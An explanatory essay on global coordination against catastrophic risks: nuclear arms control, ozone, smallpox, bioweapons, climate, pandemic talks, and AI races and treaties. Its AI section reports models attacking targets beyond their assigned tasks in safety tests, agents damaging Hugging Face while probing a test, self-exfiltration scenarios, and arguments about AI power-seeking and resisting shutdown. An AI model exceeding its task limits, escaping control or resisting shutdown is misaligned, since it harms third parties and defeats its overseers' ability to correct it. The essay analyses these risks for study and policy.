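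Some of the less visible arrangements have survived. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run centres that can exchange urgent messages at any hour. Washington used these centres on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that US forces were not preparing to attack Russia. China has far fewer such agreements with Russia and almost none with the United States, but it did give advance notice of missile tests in 2024 and 2026. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) therefore suggests starting with a three-way agreement on launch notices. It also says China might accept the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to exceed that number. Such a limit would not reduce China's forces, but it could reassure the other two about how far the build-up would go.

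The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members find it harder and harder to agree on anything new. They review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

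The treaty still binds its members when a conference fails, and countries at this one repeatedly expressed their support for it. A withdrawal would do more damage. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a law to withdraw if the country's leaders decided to (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, 2026). Iran had not left by then, and its foreign minister had said on 1 November that it was still a member and kept its commitments (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026).

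### What each side can claim

People who expect humanity to survive without new global arrangements can fairly say that *One World or None* overstated its case. Humanity has lived with the bomb for 81 years without a world authority, including long periods when the nuclear powers hardly trusted each other. International control might also have been less safe than it sounded. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, governments would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and in any serious crisis each would be tempted to rebuild first.

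The record doesn't prove that the present arrangement is safe, since it is consistent with a yearly chance of use above 1%. Avoiding nuclear war also took some coordination. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to strike a bargain in 1962, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented some of the nuclear states that Kennedy expected from emerging. If New START's expiry leads to larger arsenals and more frequent crises, that will strengthen the case that agreements mattered. If little changes over the next few decades, deterrence will deserve more of the credit.

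The record also partly supports the other two views. Missile submarines that could survive a first strike were a technical solution to part of the problem, though a technical failure in the warning satellites caused the false alarm at Petrov's command post. The 1995 notice was lost through a failure of capacity, which reliable message forwarding would have prevented at almost no cost.

The lesson is less certain to apply to other dangers. Bomb material is hard to make, so there are only nine nuclear governments to deter or bargain with, and each has cities and leaders it wants to protect. A missile can also usually be traced to its source. Someone who released an engineered pathogen might have no territory to threaten and might never be identified, so the deterrence that may have prevented nuclear war would do little to stop them.

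## What agreements on ozone, disease, biological weapons and climate have achieved

Governments can try to deter a nuclear rival, but not a virus or a thinning ozone layer. They have tried to deal with such dangers by agreement since the nineteenth century, with very mixed results. The results depended mostly on what each country could gain by doing its part and by cheating.

### The ozone layer

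Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them altogether, and every country has now joined the protocol.

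The United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion in 1985 prices. Americans would gain $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone, mainly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer, and $3,575 billion if other countries made the cuts too. These benefits were spread over more than a century, so the estimates are shaky. But even if the estimated benefit of acting alone was sixty times too high, it would still have exceeded the cost.

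The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made about the same early cuts in CFCs out of self-interest, which would make the Montreal Protocol largely symbolic. Their argument is less convincing for the later, deeper cuts and for poor countries. India and China wanted cheap refrigerators, and skin cancer was a smaller danger to most of their people. They joined in the early 1990s, after rich countries had set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Poor countries also got ten more years to make the cuts.

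The treaty also made staying out expensive, because members could not trade in CFCs with non-members. Suppose switching to other chemicals costs a country $3 billion, while staying out costs it $5 billion in lost trade if everyone else has joined, and proportionally less if fewer have. Joining is then cheaper once countries with more than 60% of the market have joined. The trade ban therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. Barrett considers the ban central to the treaty's success. Members hardly ever had to use it. The threat was credible because the ban also stopped factories from moving to countries without limits on CFCs.

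Cheap substitutes helped a lot, but industry had not developed most of them when negotiations began. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. American producers preferred an international limit to a national one, which would have given foreign competitors an advantage. The treaty created the market for substitutes, and as their costs fell, the treaty became easier to tighten. Few governments would have agreed to ban CFCs if that had meant giving up refrigeration, whatever the trade penalties.

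The first substitutes for CFCs, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damage ozone, though less. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NASA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds and still expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in the 2070s (*Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, 2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000,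 relative to their level before the hole appeared.

Some producers have broken the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Using air measurements, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material, because its drafters expected their use to decline and little to leak. But use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now leaks, compared with the 0.5% expected. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

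It is hard to know how much worse ozone loss would have been without the treaty. In a NASA team's simulation, where production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year, about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. But given the American cost estimates, some governments would probably have acted to prevent this even without a treaty, so the simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect.

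### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

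Eradication is a weakest-link good, because if even one country fails to eliminate smallpox, every country has to keep vaccinating. A country where people were dying of the disease had a strong reason to eliminate it but might not be able to afford to. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home but were still paying for vaccinations, which occasionally killed people, so they could save money by helping the poorest countries finish. The campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years, and eradication saves an estimated $1 billion or more every year, so it paid for itself in about four months.

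The Cold War did little to hinder smallpox eradication because neither superpower had to give up an advantage or trust the other. A government that secretly let smallpox spread at home would mainly have hurt its own people. But even a very worthwhile agreement can fail if nobody organises the funding. The World Health Assembly approved the budget for the intensified campaign with only two votes to spare, and Henderson, who led it, was often short of money.

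Biology also helped the campaign against smallpox. The virus has no animal host, its rash makes cases easy to find, and the freeze-dried vaccine survives hot weather. Governments began a similar campaign against polio in 1988, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread a long way before anyone notices. Conflict and distrust of vaccinators have made the work harder. Both campaigns had broad international support and could succeed only if every country stopped transmission, so their different results have more to do with the diseases and with conditions where the last cases occur than with international coordination.

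### Biological weapons

In 1972, while helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox and other diseases for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

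The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Suppose a secret programme is worth 1 point to a government if nobody finds it and −5 if somebody does. The government gains on average by cheating as long as the chance of discovery is below one in six. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being perfect, but they have to find a fair share of secret programmes. That is difficult in biology, because a vaccine plant can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and a weapons laboratory can be small.

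Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The United States argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Iraq's case gives that argument some support. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than any treaty was likely to grant, and they still needed about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. But they eventually succeeded, which suggests that persistent inspection is better than none.

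The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and used chemical weapons afterwards. Inspectors can count declared weapons more reliably than they can find undeclared ones, and catching a violator doesn't guarantee that anyone will punish it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has probably had some effect as a norm, since no government openly claims to have such weapons. The United States had given up its own before the treaty, mostly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want biological ones to spread. The treaty therefore worked best on governments that saw little use for the weapons, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, which built the largest programme.

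### Climate

Countries have a much stronger incentive to free ride on climate. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage gains only $10, so it won't pay, even though the world would gain. If better technology cuts the cost to $8, that country will act, but one that suffers only a fiftieth of the damage still won't. If the clean option becomes cheaper than the dirty one, both will switch for their own benefit.

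The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country could therefore join, but joining required little. Trade restrictions helped with CFCs but are hard to copy for climate, because nearly every traded product involves some emissions and a complete trade ban would be ruinous. The European Union has begun a milder version by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement.

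The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. German subsidies helped create the early market for panels, and Chinese factories then made them cheaply. Neither country needed a worldwide agreement to do this, and everyone can now buy the panels. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) quotes the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, as saying that renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world.

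Cheaper technology has not yet reduced total emissions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates them at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and fossil fuel emissions were still rising. It projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries met all their current pledges and continued with similar efforts, warming would be 2.6°C. If they also met their net-zero targets, it would be 2.1°C.

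The warming projected for this century under current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 estimate to 2.8°C in the 2025 estimate, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). The warming projected if countries keep their pledges rose, mainly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026). The gap between the two projections narrowed, largely because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge.

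When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections of warming were roughly 3–3.5°C. Cheap clean energy has probably contributed more to the fall in projections since then than the agreement has, since the agreement could not force anyone to act. But the two are hard to separate, because governments' targets encouraged the investment that lowered costs. The case for technical progress is strong here, provided it includes the subsidies that paid for that progress.

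### The pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement aims for WHO to receive 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

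Vaccine makers need virus samples from countries with outbreaks, and those countries need vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a sharing system for influenza. The new annex would cover other pathogens, but laboratories can now copy a genetic sequence in seconds, which makes it harder to ensure that everyone who profits from a sequence gives something back.

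Governments cannot sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. They missed a deadline in May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens to include and which laboratories and databases could take part. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text. Negotiators will meet three more times between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then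 ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The delay looks more like hard bargaining than free riding, since most governments seem to want some version of the deal. The main test of a finished annex would come in an emergency, when a government whose own people are dying may block vaccine exports regardless of what it has signed, as India's restrictions during Covid-19 suggest.

### Mirror life

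Scientists can sometimes agree to hold back from risky research before governments get involved. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped.

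Restraint was unusually easy in this case. Few laboratories have the skills to work towards a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought one was probably at least a decade away. Those who stopped also gave up little. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells, and the scientists did not ask anyone to stop that work. A country would also gain no obvious military advantage from an organism that could infect its own people and crops.

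This restraint may not last, because the unilateralist's curse gets worse as more laboratories become able to make mirror bacteria. A similar norm has failed before. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies until they had resolved the safety questions. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced that he had done it. A Chinese court imprisoned him, but only after the children had been born. If someone released mirror bacteria, punishing them afterwards would not contain the bacteria.

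### What treaties usually achieve

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that measured a treaty's effects. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 suitable studies. The team combined the results of the 82 better ones.

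The review described in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security mostly did not, and some may have made things worse. For example, the review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to a rise in child labour.

According to a summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that negotiators could change and that seemed to help. That fits the success of the Montreal Protocol, which included a trade ban, and the failure of the biological convention, which had nothing similar. But governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and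 Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries often keep treaties because the treaties require little of them. Adding penalties to a treaty that governments don't want to keep might only persuade them not to join.

Successful treaties can also be the hardest to evaluate. Researchers often compare members with non-members, which is impossible once every country has joined. A treaty can also help countries outside it. Suppose one cuts pollution by 30% among its members, and the cheap substitutes it encourages cut pollution by 25% everywhere else. A simple comparison would show an effect of only 5 percentage points. A treaty may also appear to have made a problem worse if the problem is growing in the countries that join first. This could partly explain the result on child labour.

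The 224 studies also cover only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and researchers may have chosen unusual ones. Hoffman and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a signed treaty will work, but they don't show that treaties can't work. Their average is weak evidence about whether a particular treaty will work when every member gains by complying.

### Which dangers resemble the successes

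| Agreement | Type of problem | Outcome so far | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Sum of efforts, with large gains for big countries acting alone | CFCs almost gone, ozone slowly recovering | National self-interest, trade ban, payments and substitutes |
| Smallpox eradication | Weakest link | Complete success | Huge savings, a suitable disease and outside money |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Mutual restraint that is hard to observe | A norm against the weapons, but massive Soviet cheating | No inspections or penalties |
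| Paris Agreement | Sum of efforts, with strong free riding | 2.8°C projected under current policies | Weak incentives, partly offset by cheap clean energy |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Exchange of pathogens for medicines | Adopted but not in force | Disputes over the terms of exchange |
| Halt on mirror life | Restraint by a few laboratories | No mirror bacteria so far | Small benefits from going ahead, and technical difficulty |

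Most of the successes required little sacrifice, which limits what we can learn from them about existential risk. Rival governments can clearly cooperate when each gains by doing its part, but there is much less evidence that they will give up something they think could decide a war.

The potent greenhouse gases that worried RAND's researchers are the threat most like CFCs. Making the planet uninhabitable would take hundreds of megatons of them, and the kind of air monitoring that exposed the CFC-11 violations would probably detect such production early. Governments would also lose little by agreeing to stop it. Mirror bacteria seem similar to CFCs for now, but may not be once hundreds of laboratories can make them.

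Engineered pathogens combine difficulties from two other cases. As with smallpox, a failure in one country can endanger all the others, but someone may also release a pathogen deliberately, whereas nobody was trying to bring smallpox back while Henderson's teams were eliminating it. As with the Soviet weapons programme, outsiders may not see the work. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences would be a partial remedy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the biological convention and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring this everywhere, but predicts that governments will find it hard to agree on new obligations. Screening would cost far less than giving up fossil fuels, and most DNA companies do not want to supply a terrorist.

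## Artificial intelligence: does safety wait on agreement or on knowledge?

Checking orders costs a DNA company little, but an AI company that slows down may lose its lead, and its government may fear losing much more. If developers know how to build a safe system but skip precautions to stay ahead, they need an agreement with their rivals. If nobody knows how to build a safe system, agreeing to be careful won't help, though agreeing to wait might.

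### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

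A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × *s* from the cut. But the cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. At *s* = 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so the team benefits from the cut. At *s* = 0.3 the gain is only 0.003, and the team would do better to be more careful. The two effects balance at *s* = 0.5, so the winner builds an AI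 with a 50% chance of causing a disaster, although neither team wants one.

With *n* teams, the balance is at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
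|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to haste (a higher µ). Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. But they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to skimp on safety.

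In the model, information surprisingly increases the danger. When everyone knows everything, the best team sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, it takes half the possible precautions if its lead is 0.5, but only a tenth if its lead is 0.1. Inspectors could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing that it is close, if no agreement limits what the teams do next. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust, and so agreement, harder to build.

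The model's results favour agreement because it assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. Suppose instead that the best known methods give a 90% chance of safety. Two racing teams would still stop at 50%, so an agreement to be careful would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. If the best methods gave only a 40% chance, both teams would already be using them fully, because cutting safety isn't worthwhile when it is below 50%. The risk would be 60%, and agreeing to be careful wouldn't reduce it. The teams would need better methods or an agreement not to build the system yet.

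### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, contrary to a common hope, rivals may not stop even when the danger is large, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they caused it.

In an example with invented numbers, two players can each deploy a powerful AI that has a 50% chance of being safe. Deploying it costs 10. If it is safe, whoever deployed it first gains 100 and the other player gains nothing. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and each player loses 200. The player who goes first expects 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. The player who goes second expects −100, because it faces the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the AI, which would be worth 0, but going first beats going second by 40. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the figures would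 be −460 and −500, and going first would still be better by 40 because both players face the same expected loss from a catastrophe.

Players go ahead despite expecting a loss when the prize falls within a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". In the example, this range runs from 20 to 220, or to 1,020 with the larger catastrophe. A player who thinks its system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its chance of safety at 60% and its rival's at 50%, going first is worth an extra tenth of the loss from the catastrophe. So the people who most fear a disaster can have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

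The cancellation depends on being certain that the rival will deploy. If a player thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will wait, waiting is worth −100 × (1 − *p*), which beats −60 once *p* is above 40%. With the larger catastrophe, waiting is better once *p* is above 8%. A greater danger therefore does make restraint easier, provided each player thinks the other might wait. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that his own model starts later, when the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. His model describes well what happens after the two sides stop trusting each other, but it doesn't show that they must reach that point.

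Knowledge would also shrink the suicide region. If research raised the chance of safety from 50% to 95%, the region would run only from about 10.5 to 21. With a prize of 100, the player who went first would expect a gain of 75. But in Tan's model, safety improves with the time spent on research before deployment, and players in a race spend less time on it.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they don't change the payoffs. He thinks a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race either, unless it led governments to change the rules. He suggests making developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. He admits that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help. He also suggests sharing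 the prize. In the example, the runner-up would need a guarantee of about 48% of it. Either measure could work among companies in one country. But no authority can collect a deposit from the United States or China, so between states both measures would need the kind of agreement that is missing.

### A treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that developers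 are not on track to solve alignment in time.

The treaty's main limit is on the number of operations developers can use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10^22 would require neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

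Inspectors could check this because large-scale training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would take a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to see what the chips were being used for.

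Counting chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After five years, training that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below even the threshold for monitoring, and sixteen chips could finish it in three days. A single discovery can also cut the computing needed sharply. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

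The treaty would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and they propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find violations. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers with a new idea are easier to hide than a data centre that uses a lot of power. The research ban would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, and in this way is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

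The treaty would also have to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that delay weakens the plan, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires more intrusive checks.

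Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps. Their conditions for ending the halt include a record of several years of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. So even the most ambitious proposal for agreement relies on knowledge to end the halt. In Gan's model, too, an extra year was enough only if safety research was productive.

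### Could obedient systems still cause a disaster?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks humanity could die out even if researchers solved alignment, so that every AI system did what its owner wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he told several stories in which AI leads to extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. He focused on processes, such as wars and economies, that continue in much the same way whoever performs each part.

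Suppose companies run entirely by AI grow by 10% a year, and companies that keep people in charge grow by 5%. If the two groups start out equal in size, the automated group will be about four times as large after 30 years. Any owner could put people back in charge, but that company would fall behind and others would take its place. If the automated companies came to use land, energy or water that people need, no single owner could stop them.

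Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that better cooperation would help with nearly every danger. But he thought good alignment between each system and its owner would basically prevent the disasters in Critch's stories. The owners in them accept less reliable systems because those systems are more capable, and end up unable to collect any profit from companies they nominally own, which they wouldn't have wanted. If a reliable system performs 10% worse than an unreliable one, competition may force owners to take the unreliable one. If research cuts the difference to 1%, many more of them can refuse it. Christiano ranked better cooperation above some other ways of helping people solve problems, but below making their beliefs about the world more accurate.

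Critch answered that he didn't think cooperation was the whole problem, but that people are failing to cooperate on alignment and so need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. The two men's views moved closer during the exchange, but they still disagreed about how reliable a system has to be before companies use it. Critch expects a company to ask whether a system is reliable enough to help it compete, but it has much less reason to ask whether a world full of such systems would be safe for people.

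Christiano's reply is strongest where a badly behaved system would hurt its own owner, and weaker where the harm falls on others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a perfectly obedient AI adviser would tell each state to race, and the advice would be correct for that state. Good advisers might help states negotiate or monitor each other, but only if the states wanted an agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats misalignment and competitive deployment as separate routes to catastrophe, which may need different safeguards.

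### What developers can and can't do

A treaty does not make an AI system safe. A modern system's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training.

Tests in 2026 suggest that more capable AI systems do not automatically behave better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in simulations before its release, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A more skilled model also completes more of the attacks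 it attempts, so the increase does not prove that Astra was more likely to attempt one.

OpenAI then shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company could detect the problem but had not fixed it in time, which is some evidence that knowledge was lacking. It also chose to lose sales rather than release the model, so competition had not stopped it from being cautious.

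Some people hope that AI systems will soon do much of the alignment research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are good enough might already be dangerous. Their objection is weaker where people can check the results. For example, researchers can hide a known fault in a model and see whether an automated researcher's method finds it, although this tests only for faults that people have thought of.

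So far the evidence on automated research is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and better models have appeared since. Still, the results suggest that running experiments is easier to automate than judging what they show, and alignment research needs both.

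Better knowledge could also make agreement easier. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers, who disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous, face the same difficulty as countries unsure where a climate threshold lies. Mengesha found that developers' safety policies set out when each company should tighten its own precautions, but not how several companies would respond together. The paper proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance for what they will do if, for example, a model copies itself out of its developer's control. They could do this without first agreeing how likely such an event is.

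### Doubts about the danger

If AI is not very dangerous, humanity's survival doesn't depend on reaching agreement about it or on learning how to make it safe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the common argument that AI is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable AI will seek it. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that many systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

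The argument can also be made mathematically, by shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes. Shutdown is a single outcome, while staying switched on leads to many, so most shuffles produce an agent that prefers to stay on. Thorstad objects that training does not pick values at random. A person who could help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but having three harmful options out of four doesn't give a decent person a 75% chance of harming her.

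Other arguments rely on cases where a system learned the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to open chests but collected keys instead. Thorstad points out that many of these systems were very simple, and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

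He makes a strong case that the danger does not follow from logic alone. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, because a system can describe good behaviour and then behave badly while pursuing a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seem to have been seeking information about how a test worked, and they did not need a desire for power to do damage. But neither that attack nor any other incident so far has come close to disempowering humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a different reason for calm, since it expects institutions to have decades to adapt.

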